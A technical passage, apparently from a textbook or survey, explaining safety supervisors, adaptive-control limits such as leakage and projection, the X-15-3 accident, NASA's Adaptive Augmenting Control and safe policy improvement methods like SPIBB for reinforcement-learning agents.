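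The proof requires a finite set of states that are all reachable from one another, bounded rewards and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, so the supervisor's probability of interrupting can approach 1 over time but never reach it. For example, the probability could be 1 − 1/log t after t steps. After a million steps, the supervisor would then still let through about 7% of the actions it meant to stop. Other schedules can reduce that share, but not to zero.

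This is acceptable for a robot that might get wet, but not for one about to hit a cyclist. At the blind corner, Q-learning would eventually learn the value of cutting the corner, because the supervisor would sometimes allow it and the robot would sometimes crash. If the supervisor always prevents the crash, the agent needs another sign of the danger, such as a penalty. So it makes sense to penalise overrides that the agent's proposal caused, but not those with an outside cause, such as rain or a person who needs the robot elsewhere.

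### Penalising proposals that the fallback could improve on

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, present a method meant to produce agents that are safe once the supervisor is gone. It compares the risk of the proposed action with the risk of handing over to the fallback, and overrides the agent when

risk of proposal − risk of fallback > η,

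where η is a small tolerance. Suppose η is 1%. If the proposal has a 3% chance of ending in an accident and the fallback 1%, the fallback takes over. If the risks are 40.5% and 40%, the agent stays in control, because an override would hardly help. A rule that overrode every action with a risk above 2% would step in both times.

When the supervisor overrides a proposal, the learner records it with a reward of −1 and treats the run as finished. The fallback's later actions don't count as the agent's experience. Wagener and colleagues prove that if the learner comes within ε of the best possible score in this modified task, its risk without the supervisor is at most

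estimated risk of the fallback from the start + (η + σ)/(1 − γ) + ε,

where σ allows for errors in the risk estimates. Small tolerances add up here. With γ = 0.99 and no estimation error, an η of 0.001 can add 0.1 to the risk. There is also a cost in performance, which depends on how often the supervisor would have overridden the best policy. Over-intervention during training can therefore leave the agent worse at its task even after the supervisor has gone.

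The guarantee holds only if every state has at least one action the supervisor would allow. A robot moving at 10 metres per second that can brake at only 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so it has no such action when it is 5 metres from a wall. It will be penalised whatever it proposes, and the reward it earned by driving there fast may outweigh the penalty.

An experiment with a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, suggests that this condition matters. The robot had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A supervisor that checked only the predicted height after the next action prevented every violation in training, but the resulting policies were consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think this was probably because the supervisor sometimes left the robot no permitted action. Supervisors that planned several steps ahead produced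 policies that were consistently safe without supervision. A perfect safety record under supervision is therefore poor evidence that an agent will be safe without it.

### Retraining while the fallback is in control

In the original simplex designs, an overridden controller stayed off until a person switched it back on. Neural Simplex, built by Phan and colleagues, retrains the controller and returns control to it automatically.

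While the fallback runs the machine, the neural controller keeps proposing actions, which are not carried out. The system simulates each action for a single step, heavily penalizes unrecoverable ones, and scores the rest on performance. It then retrains the controller on these results. Phan and colleagues chose not to train the controller on the fallback's actions because it might learn to imitate the fallback and perform worse.

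They tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among twelve obstacles. In 10,000 runs, the fallback took over in 456, which allowed about 71,000 retraining updates. They then ran the old and new controllers without the supervisor from the same 1,000 starting points:

| Result | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 8 |
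| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

These updates helped more than three million extra steps of ordinary training, probably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover had met. But the obstacles never moved, so the test provides little evidence about how the rover would perform in unfamiliar places.

The second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin is dangerous and the device can't take it back, so the fallback turns off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the controller. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. In a separate test from 1,000 starting points, the original controller proposed an unrecoverable dose every time and the retrained one never did. The retrained controller's average reward was 2.9 times as high.

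These improvements are large, but the controller was weak to begin with. The retraining also relies on a model to predict what the rejected action would have done. If the model leaves out a hazard, neither the supervisor nor the retrained controller will account for it.

### Handing control back

A supervisor that returns control as soon as the state is safe may have to take it away again immediately. Suppose it switches to a fallback controller whenever a robot strays more than 0.6 metres from its path. The fallback steers back to 0.59 metres, the agent regains control and steers out again, and the supervisor intervenes again. With 20 checks a second, this cycle could repeat ten times a second. The steering jerks back and forth while the robot stays near the edge of its safe region.

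Engineers can prevent this with two thresholds, an arrangement called *hysteresis*. For example, the fallback could take over at 0.6 metres and return control at 0.3. Between the two thresholds, the current controller stays in charge. Phan and colleagues' rover worked similarly. At full speed, the fallback took over when the next step would leave an obstacle less than 0.41 metres away, and it returned control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. For the pancreas, they instead simulated the neural controller and returned control only if it went ten simulated steps without another override.

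Another solution is a minimum waiting time, or *dwell time*, before the agent regains control. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot used a minimum of 12.45 seconds, the longest its fallback had needed in simulation to settle back onto the path from any state where the fallback might take over. The delay should apply only to returning control, since the supervisor must always be able to take over at once.

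Waiting also prevents a less obvious problem. Two controllers can each be stable alone and yet become unstable when the system switches quickly between them. Suppose a robot has a position error x and a heading error y, and two controllers change them at each step as follows:

- Controller A makes the new x equal to 2y and the new y zero.
- Controller B makes the new x zero and the new y equal to 2x.

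Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps. But if they alternate at every step, starting with A, the errors go from (1, 1) to (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and (0, 16). Each controller doubles the error left by the previous one and changes it to the other kind. If each keeps control for at least two steps, both errors disappear.

For more general systems, engineers can give each controller its own energy-like function V, as in the section on fallbacks. Suppose V falls at least as fast as e^(−kt) while its controller is active, and is at most m times as large as the other controller's V in any state. A switch can then multiply the measured energy by m, and a wait of length T multiplies it by e^(−kT). The system is stable if the wait more than makes up for the switch:

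T > (ln m)/k.

If V halves every second and m is 4, any wait longer than two seconds is enough. Some switches can come sooner if the average wait, called the *average dwell time*, is long enough. Jäger and colleagues suggest that using this average would give the learned policy more time in control but require stricter monitoring. The formula applies only if both controllers are stable, which nobody has established for most adaptive policies, so the supervisor must still check every proposal after it returns control.

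### When a safe state is not enough

Neither hysteresis nor waiting changes the policy. If the robot tries to cut the same blind corner every morning, being in a safe state a minute later is no reason to expect it to act differently the next day. Each repetition also relies on the supervisor working. If the supervisor fails once in 1,000 overrides and has to step in at that corner ten times a day, the robot will have an unprotected encounter about every 100 days.

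A reasonable rule is to return control to an unchanged policy only if the cause of the override was temporary and a simulation of the policy from the present state predicts no further override soon. A gust of wind or a child running across the pavement is usually a temporary cause. If the policy would make the same unsafe proposal when the situation recurs, the supervisor should keep the policy out of that situation until the policy has changed. The policy could still drive the robot elsewhere, while the fallback handles the corner.

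Engineers can check for this by saving the state at each override and running the policy on it again. A changed policy should stop proposing the unsafe action there and in similar states, such as the same corner at other speeds. It should also pass the update gate, since retraining that fixes one corner may make the robot worse at others. If overrides continue but the proposals turn out to be harmless, engineers should examine the supervisor before retraining the agent to satisfy it.

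## Limiting how far an adaptive controller may depart from its reference

Engineers can test a retrained policy before putting it into service, as the next section explains. An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs, often dozens of times a second, so there is no time to test each change. Engineers therefore have to build the limits into the rule that makes the changes.

In model reference adaptive control, an adaptation rule adjusts the controller to shrink the gap between the machine and its reference model. Engineers can prove that this works under ideal conditions, but under realistic ones the adjustments can continue until the controller makes the machine unstable.

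### How the controller comes to match its model

Suppose a much simplified rocket has tilted by x degrees, and its engines steer it with a correction u. The tilt changes at the rate

x′ = ax + u.

Nobody knows the number a. If it is positive, a small tilt grows by itself, because the air pushes the nose further over. The controller applies

u = −θx + r,

where r is the guidance command and θ is a *gain*, which determines how strongly the engines respond to a given tilt. The reference model is

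x_m′ = −a_m x_m + r,

where a_m is a positive number that the engineers choose. When the command is zero, the model's tilt dies away.

The rocket would behave exactly like the model if θ had the value θ* = a + a_m. Since a is unknown, the controller has to adjust θ during the flight. It measures the error e = x − x_m and changes the gain at the rate

θ′ = γex,

where γ now sets the speed of adaptation. If the rocket tilts further than the model in the same direction, e and x have the same sign and the gain rises. If it tilts less far, the gain falls.

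To prove that this is stable, subtract the model's equation from the rocket's:

e′ = −a_m e − (θ − θ*)x.

Then combine the error in the tilt and the error in the gain into a single quantity:

V = e²/2 + (θ − θ*)²/(2γ).

This is a Lyapunov function, like the energy-like functions in the section on fallbacks. Its rate of change is

V′ = −a_m e² − (θ − θ*)ex + (θ − θ*)ex = −a_m e².

The two terms that contain the unknown θ* cancel. V therefore never rises, and it falls whenever e is not zero, so neither error can grow without limit. Because V also can't fall below zero, e approaches zero if the commands stay bounded.

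The earliest version of the method had no such proof. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace it to the *MIT rule*, which Whitaker and colleagues published in 1958. This rule changes θ in whichever direction reduces the squared error fastest:

θ′ = −ke × (the change in e for a small change in θ).

For the rocket, the quantity in brackets is roughly −x after smoothing, which delays it. The MIT rule is therefore almost the same as the rule above, but the delay means that the two terms in V′ no longer cancel. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the MIT rule can cause instability, especially when there is enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the gain. From the 1960s onwards, researchers replaced it with rules derived from Lyapunov functions.

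Even with the newer rule, the error can vanish without θ reaching the correct value. Suppose a = 1, a_m = 2 and γ = 1, so the correct gain is 3. The command is zero, the model stays upright, and the rocket starts with a tilt of 1 and a gain of 0. The tilt grows at first, the gain rises, and the rocket returns to upright with a gain of about 2.41. Adaptation then stops because no error remains. If guidance later commands a turn, the rocket will at first respond differently from the model because its gain is still wrong, even if it has tracked the model perfectly for an hour.

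### How a shrinking error can lead to instability

The proof assumes that nothing disturbs the rocket. Suppose instead that a steady wind adds 1 to the rate at which the rocket tilts. With the correct gain of 3, the rocket leans at 0.5. The command is still zero, so e equals x and the gain changes at the rate x², which is never negative. As the gain θ rises, the lean shrinks to 1/(θ − 1). The lean never reaches zero, so the gain keeps rising. After about eight minutes, the gain has passed 12 and the lean is less than 0.1.

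A high gain does no harm in the simple model, but a real engine takes time to swing into position, so a controller with a very high gain overcorrects, first one way and then the other. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) gives the exact limits for a similar system whose actuator behaves like a damped spring. For an actuator with a natural frequency of 10 radians per second and a damping ratio of 0.7, the rocket is stable only if the gain is between 1 and about 12.2. So the controller steadily reduces the error for nearly eight minutes, and then the rocket starts to swing out of control.

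Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed in 1982, and in more detail in 1985, that the standard adaptive controllers of the time could make a machine unstable if it had fast dynamics that the model left out. The controllers' stability proofs were correct, but they covered only the modelled machine. On the real one, a rapidly oscillating command or a small persistent disturbance could cause instability.

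### Dead zones, leakage and projection

Researchers responded with several ways of limiting adaptation. The simplest is a *dead zone*, which stops adaptation while the error is below some threshold. For the rocket in the wind, a threshold of 0.2 stops the gain from rising past 6, well inside the stable range, but a threshold of 0.05 lets it reach 21, which is far too high. To choose the threshold, engineers need to know how large an error the disturbances can cause. A dead zone also reduces accuracy, because the controller ignores small errors even on a calm day, when it could safely remove them.

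*Leakage* continually pulls the gain back towards a nominal value θ₀:

θ′ = γex − σ(θ − θ₀).

If σ is 0.05 and the nominal value is 3, the gain settles at about 4.6 in the wind. But leakage also undoes useful adaptation. Suppose there is no wind and the engineers chose a nominal gain of 0, which is too low to keep this rocket upright. Leakage keeps reducing the gain towards 0, and only a lasting error can keep it above 0. The rocket ends up leaning at about 0.22, whereas without leakage it would have returned to upright.

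*Projection* keeps the gain within a fixed range. In Hussain and colleagues' version, adaptation towards the edge of the range slows as the gain gets close and stops at the edge. Adaptation back towards the middle continues at full speed. If the slowing starts at 5 and the limit is 6, a gain of 5.5 rises at about half the normal rate.

Hussain and colleagues prove that, with suitable limits, the error stays bounded for any bounded command. The proof covers a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. However, a bounded error can still be large, and engineers can choose the limits only if they know roughly how far *a* can vary. With a limit of 6, the controller can match its model only if *a* is no more than 4. If damage makes the rocket less stable than that, the limit prevents the controller from adapting enough.

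The methods compare as follows for the rocket in the steady wind:

| Rule | Final gain | Remaining lean |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gain | 3 | 0.50 |
| Adaptation without limits | Rises until the rocket is unstable | None settles |
| Dead zone of 0.2 | 6 | 0.20 |
| Leakage towards 3 | 4.6 | 0.28 |
| Projection with a limit of 6 | 6 | 0.20 |

All three limits leave some error that unlimited adaptation would have removed, but they keep the rocket stable and do better than the fixed gain.

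Annaswamy and Fradkov describe another approach, which keeps the original rule but requires commands that vary enough to reveal the correct settings. This is awkward for a rocket, because guidance would have to shake it continually to keep the controller well adjusted.

### The loss of X-15-3

The most serious accident involving an adaptive controller happened before most of this theory existed. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, some of them to the edge of space. Control surfaces that work well in thick air have almost no effect at such heights, so the controller needs a much higher gain. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the gains. On the third, X-15-3, an adaptive system called the MH-96 set them automatically.

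The MH-96 had separate reference models for pitch and roll. To make the aircraft follow them closely, it raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, at the edge of instability. A part called the *gain changer* measured the size of this oscillation and adjusted the gain to keep it small. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system flew 65 times and made the aircraft easier to handle outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. It also worked well despite changes to the aircraft, such as experimental pods on the wingtips.

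However, the gain changer measured stability only indirectly. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe two ways its measurement could be wrong. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements could contain the frequency it monitored, causing it to reduce the gain unnecessarily. A large, slow signal could also saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, so that the gain rose past the stable limit. On two flights, problems of this kind left the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

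The MH-96 had a maximum gain, but it suited thin air. When the aircraft descended and its control surfaces became effective again, the same gain could be far above the highest stable gain. A fixed gain limit helps only if it stays within the stable range as conditions change.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew X-15-3 on a mission to about 250,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct what happened:

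| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 drops from its carrier aircraft at 45,000 feet and starts its climb |
| 10:31:07 | The motor of a wingtip experiment starts arcing, which disturbs the electrical system for nearly three minutes |
| 10:31:40 | Adams rocks the wings for an experiment, and the aircraft starts to drift slowly to the right |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air, but leaves the MH-96 engaged |
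| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

A *limit cycle* is an oscillation that sustains itself. In this one, the control surfaces swung through their full range at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so a command that used all their movement for one left nothing for the other. The aircraft's motions grew until the loads exceeded its structural limits, and Adams was killed.

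### How far adaptation was to blame

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the 3-65 crash as the only flight accident to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. But investigators have disagreed about how much the adaptive system contributed.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky put most of the emphasis on the MH-96. They simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, entered a spin and developed a limit cycle, much as the real one did. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which has a stability proof and accounts for how far the control surfaces can move. With it, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre. They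 conclude that with such a controller, all the X-15's flights would have ended safely.

This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Dydek and colleagues worked from radio transcripts because they believed no recorded flight data was available, although Thompson and Welsh had published a record of the gain during the flight. That record shows the disturbance repeatedly pushing the gain below its proper level, which differs from one tail surface losing most of its effect. The real aircraft also came out of its spin, unlike the simulated one. The simulation shows that a modern controller can withstand a severe fault, but not that this fault caused the accident.

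Barshi and colleagues blame a wider set of failures. Nobody had required environmental tests of the experimental equipment that caused the electrical disturbance. Ground controllers kept telling Adams that he was in good shape, despite erratic data and his reports of warning lights. His main attitude display had two modes, and he seems to have mistaken one for the other. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the aircraft would very likely have survived if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions became clear.

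The original investigation also found that Adams's vertigo had contributed to the accident, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the spin and the break-up as one event. The adaptive system, the MH-96, probably didn't start the emergency. The disturbance, the displays and the failure to abort explain most of how the aircraft entered the spin, although the MH-96's reduced gain may have made it harder to control. But the adaptive system destroyed the aircraft after it had come out of the spin. Even Barshi and colleagues, who assign the least blame to adaptation, conclude that the limit cycle caused the break-up and that switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented it.

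The MH-96 could also be switched off. Adams was supposed to disengage it when he took direct control, but he was dealing with several malfunctions at once and apparently forgot. If a limit on adaptation depends on a busy person remembering to apply it, it is likely to fail when it is needed.

### Adaptation around a fixed controller

Jeb Orr, one of the engineers who re-examined the accident, also helped design Adaptive Augmenting Control (AAC) for the Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket. The rocket's conventional controller uses gains that engineers set in advance for each part of the flight. AAC multiplies this controller's commands by a number, k_T, that is normally close to 1.

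NASA's engineers wanted this extra protection because a fixed controller works only as well as the model used to design it. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, give the example of a Conestoga rocket that flew in 1995. Its engineers had the wrong frequency for one of the ways the rocket could bend. The control system reinforced the bending, and the constant steering used up the hydraulic fluid, which left the rocket uncontrollable.

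Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, describe an early version of AAC. The multiplier is k_T = k_0 + k_a, where k_0 is fixed at 0.5 and k_a changes according to

k_a′ = ((k_max − k_a)/k_max)·a·e_r² − α·k_a·y_s − β(k_T − 1).

Here a, α and β are fixed settings, so a no longer stands for an unknown property of the rocket. The maximum, k_max, is 1.5.

The first term raises the gain when the rocket responds differently from its reference model. The error e_r combines the difference in angle with its rate of change. Because e_r is squared, small errors have little effect, so the term works rather like a soft dead zone. The fraction in front shrinks to zero as k_a approaches its maximum, which serves the same purpose as projection.

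The second term lowers the gain when the steering commands contain rapid oscillations. The software calculates y_s by filtering out the slow part of the command, squaring what is left and smoothing the result. A large y_s suggests that the controller is exciting the rocket's bending, its sloshing fuel or its engine actuators. The MH-96 used a similar signal, but its circuits could saturate and hide the oscillation. Orr and VanZwieten's digital filters cannot saturate in this way.

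The third term is leakage, which pulls the multiplier back towards 1. With β = 0.05 per second and no error or oscillation, any departure from 1 halves about every 14 seconds. The controller returns to its original behaviour by itself, so the pilot doesn't have to remember to switch anything off.

These terms also keep the total gain between 0.5 and 2. When k_a reaches 1.5, the first term is zero and the other two can only lower k_a. When k_a reaches zero, the second term disappears and leakage raises k_a again. Halving or doubling the gain changes it by about 6 decibels. Engineers usually require a rocket's fixed controller to remain stable across a range this wide, so AAC can only use a margin that the design already includes.

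Orr and VanZwieten tested the law, with the same settings each time, on ten simulated flights. With a normal rocket, the multiplier stayed close to 1. In one case, they tripled the aerodynamic force that tips the rocket over and added a severe wind shear. The fixed controller lost the rocket, while AAC raised the multiplier to about 1.5 and kept the rocket stable. In another, they lowered the frequency of the first bending mode by 30% and doubled its effect on the sensors, an error of the same kind as Conestoga's. The fixed controller shook the rocket until it reached its structural limit, while AAC cut the multiplier almost to 0.5 and the rocket survived. Across the ten flights, AAC prevented the loss of the rocket in four, slightly improved performance in three and made little difference in three.

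The version that NASA flew has a simpler form:

k_T = smoothed value of [1 + K_e y_e − K_s y_s], kept within set limits.

The signal y_e measures disagreement with the reference model, y_s measures rapid oscillation, and K_e and K_s are constants. When both signals are zero, the bracket equals 1 and the multiplier settles back to 1. This version therefore has the same three effects as the early one, without a separate leakage term.

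In AAC, the fixed controller is the reference behaviour and acts throughout the flight, whereas a simplex system switches to a separate fallback. Adaptation changes only the strength of the fixed controller's commands, by a factor of at most two, and only while there is a reason to. If AAC adapts when it shouldn't, the commands will be too strong or too weak, but they will still come from a controller that engineers understand.

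The same limit restricts what AAC can fix. If a fault reduced the engines' steering effect to a quarter of normal, compensating would take four times the gain, but AAC can only double it. Leakage also means that if a rocket needs a multiplier of 1.5 for the rest of its flight, some error has to persist to keep the multiplier there. NASA's engineers accepted these drawbacks because the fixed controller already works well in normal conditions. The same design would be a poor choice for a machine whose fixed controller was inadequate from the start.

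### Evidence from analysis and flight

NASA could not rely on its usual simulations to show that adaptive augmenting control (AAC) was safe. They vary the rocket and the weather within expected limits, and the fixed controller handled these variations so well that AAC hardly did anything. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) describes a separate assessment that used several methods, because none of them covered the whole system.

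One of these was a Lyapunov proof like the one for the simple rocket. The engineers changed the design slightly to make a proof possible. The proof covers the error and leakage terms, but not the limits on the gain or the term that responds to oscillation, which NASA analysed by a different method. With leakage, it shows that the error stays small but not that it vanishes.

Another analysis assumed worst-case adaptation and calculated how much the gain could vary over time before a normal rocket became unstable. Checking the rocket only at constant gains of 0.5 and 2 would not have been enough, because a system can be stable at each setting and unstable when it moves quickly between them, as the two alternating controllers in the previous section showed. Engineers who let a delivery robot learn how strongly to apply a fixed steering controller would also need to check that the robot stays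 stable as that strength changes.

The assessment also found that adapting unnecessarily can reduce stability. A simplified rocket with nothing wrong with it lost some of its stability margin when the engineers changed its gain, because its original gain was already the best choice. But VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues report that in detailed simulations with AAC active, the rocket could tolerate an average of 5 decibels more gain, a factor of nearly 1.8, before it became unstable.

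In 2013, NASA tested AAC on an F/A-18 jet programmed to respond as slowly as the much larger rocket. The jet flew 95 launch-like trajectories, some with simulated faults that AAC had to correct. In other tests, engineers made one of the jet's structural vibrations unstable, and AAC brought it under control. These tests are better evidence than simulation alone because the vibration, sensors and actuators were real, although they belonged to a jet rather than a rocket.

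AAC first flew on the Space Launch System on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. It stayed active until the main engines shut down, and the multiplier generally stayed between 0.9 and 1.1. The exception was in yaw between about 110 and 130 seconds after launch, when the two boosters were burning out unevenly, but the change was within the range engineers had predicted. AAC was also more active in roll than it had been in simulations. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues attribute this to friction in the bearings on which the engines swivel, because adding that friction to the model increased activity in roll.

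The Space Launch System carried its first crew on Artemis II, launched on 1 April 2026. An early assessment by NASA (2026) found that the rocket had put the Orion spacecraft accurately on course, but it doesn't report how much AAC changed the gain. The best flight evidence from the rocket itself therefore still comes from Artemis I, where AAC did no harm but the fixed controller needed little help. The evidence that AAC could save a rocket in trouble still comes from the simulations and the F/A-18.

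## Testing a learned policy against the old one before it takes over

When a delivery robot learns a new policy overnight, engineers can compare it with the old one before putting it into use, either on recorded trips or in a limited trial. Recorded trips are cheaper and put nobody at risk, but they show what happened when the old policy chose the actions, and the new one would often choose differently.

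### Estimating the candidate's return from the incumbent's trips

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, deal with this by *importance weighting*. A recorded trip counts for more if the candidate would have been more likely than the incumbent to make the same choices, and for less if it would have been less likely. The weight of a trip is the product, over all its steps, of

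(candidate's probability of the action taken) / (incumbent's probability of that action).

Multiplying each trip's return (its total reward) by its weight and averaging the results gives an estimate of the candidate's return.

Suppose the robot makes one choice per trip. The incumbent takes the main road 80% of the time, for a return of 0.5, and an alley 20% of the time, for a return of 0.8. Its average return is 0.56. A candidate would take the alley 60% of the time. Road trips then have a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and alley trips have a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The estimate is

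0.8 × (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.2 × (3 × 0.8) = 0.68,

which is what the candidate would really earn. If the incumbent had never used the alley, the records would contain no evidence about it, and the estimate would be too low.

The estimate alone isn't enough, because it depends heavily on a few alley trips. The gate therefore calculates a lower confidence bound, a figure that the candidate's true return should exceed with, say, 95% confidence. It accepts the candidate only if this bound is at least as high as the incumbent's return. With a standard t-test, and the same mix of trips, three possible candidates get these results:

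| Candidate's use of the alley | Estimated return | Lower bound from 100 trips | Lower bound from 400 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.539 | 0.565 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.536 | 0.609 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.533 | 0.668 |

The gate rejects all three candidates after 100 trips, even though each is better than the old policy, and accepts them all after 400. The gap between the estimate and the bound is about five times as wide for the candidate that always takes the alley as for the one that takes it 30% of the time, because the larger change makes the estimate rely more heavily on fewer trips.

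Longer trips make this much worse. If a trip has ten such choices, their weights multiply, so under the 60% candidate a single trip can have a weight anywhere from 0.001 to 59,049. The average squared weight, which largely determines how many trips the gate needs, doubles with each choice and reaches 1,024. For the 30% candidate it reaches only 1.8. The gate can therefore use importance weighting to approve small changes to long tasks or large changes to short ones, but it may need more data than anyone has to approve large changes to long tasks.

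### Getting an honest test

Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to calculate the bound. The first relies on no false assumptions about the data, but its bound is very conservative. It produced no errors in 100,000 simulated trials, although its nominal error rate was 5%. The second, the t-test, assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which is roughly true with enough trips. The third, the *bootstrap*, resamples the recorded trips thousands of times to see how much the average varies. It needs the least data, but its real error rate can exceed the nominal one.

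Testing several policies on the same trips can also make it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. If two bad policies each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be almost 10%, and a learning algorithm may compare thousands. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the trips to choose one candidate, then test only that candidate, once, on the rest.

One test used Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Under the most cautious bound, 50 recorded attempts were never enough to approve a change. With 900, the method could approve safe improvements, and 400 were enough when the search kept the new policy close to the old one. In repeated runs, the method wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never on a small grid world or an advertising task built from a large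 company's data.

The 5% limit applies to a single update, and a later section covers how errors add up over many. The limit also holds only if the future resembles the past. If the council closes the alley on Monday, last month's trips can't support a candidate policy that relies on using it.

### Copying the incumbent where data are scarce

Engineers can let the new policy differ from the old one only where there is enough evidence, instead of accepting or rejecting it as a whole. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes one such method, SPIBB, which counts how often each action appears in the records for each state. If an action appears fewer than N times in a state, the new policy must choose it there with the same probability as the old one. The remaining probability goes to whichever well-tested action looks best.

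Suppose the records contain 100 visits to a junction. The robot took the road 75 times, the alley 20 times and a park path 5 times, matching the old policy's probabilities. All five park trips happened to be fast, so an ordinary learner would switch entirely to the park. With N = 10, SPIBB keeps the park at 5% because the records contain fewer than 10 park trips. If the alley looks better than the road, SPIBB gives it the other 95%.

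With N = 0, SPIBB is an ordinary learner. As N rises, it copies the incumbent in more places, and eventually it changes nothing. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is no more than ζ below the old one's, where

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2SA × 2^S/δ)) − estimated improvement.

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible return, and γ is the weight given to future rewards. Quadrupling N halves the first term but also reduces the estimated improvement, because the policy has less freedom to change.

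In practice this guarantee is very loose. The main experiment used a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, a γ of 0.95 and a maximum return of 1. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 128, so the theorem allows a loss far larger than any that could occur. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require an N of about 33 million. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) likewise concludes that such guarantees become useful only with huge amounts of data.

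The experiments are better evidence that the method works. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records on the grid, trained a policy on each set and looked at the worst 1% of results. Ordinary learning improved on the incumbent on average but quite often produced terrible policies, even from large sets, because some actions appeared only once or twice. Even in the worst 1%, SPIBB did at least as well as the incumbent, except with a low N and only ten recorded runs.

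The benefit of SPIBB depends on how good the old policy is. On randomly generated problems with a poor old policy, almost any change helped, and SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce. With a very good old policy, SPIBB was the only method tested that stayed safe in the worst 1% of cases.

"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" also applies SPIBB to a neural network that steers a simulated helicopter. The exact same state almost never occurs twice in this task, so this version counts similar states together. A policy learned from the records in the ordinary way flew much worse than the incumbent. SPIBB improved the average with N as low as 1, and the worst 10% of runs with N at 8 or more. The theorem doesn't cover this version, because the counts are only approximate.

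### Softer limits on change

A strict threshold treats an action seen nine times as unknown and one seen ten times as known. Laroche and colleagues tried a looser rule, which lets the new policy reduce the probability of a rarely seen action but not raise it. In the example, the new policy could drop the park path if the five trips had gone badly. This version has no guarantee, but it was usually safer and better in their experiments. One reason is that the old policy tends to choose good actions, so the actions it rarely takes are often worse than average. When they collected the data with random actions instead, the stricter version did slightly better.

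*Soft-SPIBB* replaces the threshold with an error budget in each state. Changing an action's probability uses more of the budget when there is less data on that action. The robot could then use the park path slightly more often after five good trips. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) reports that Soft-SPIBB finds better policies than SPIBB but has a weaker guarantee. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* later showed that the original Soft-SPIBB algorithms were not provably safe, and offered a corrected version that performed almost as well.

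All these methods compare returns, which may leave out harm to people. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore combines safe policy improvement with a shield.

### Larger problems

SPIBB's computing time grows with the square of both the number of states and the number of actions. With four actions, a thousand states require about 16 million operations per pass, and a million states require 16 trillion.

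Bianchi, Castellini and Farinelli, in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Single and Multi-Agent Systems*, reduce this by calculating only what they need. One of their methods updates only the actions that appear often enough in the records, and another plans only from the agent's current state. They tested these on simulated computer networks, where each computer has nine possible states and an agent that can act or do nothing. Both methods failed with 32 computers, which give the network about 10³⁰ possible states and over four billion possible joint actions. A third method improved on the old policy at that size because it used a map of which computers affect each other and counted data for small groups of computers rather than for the whole network.

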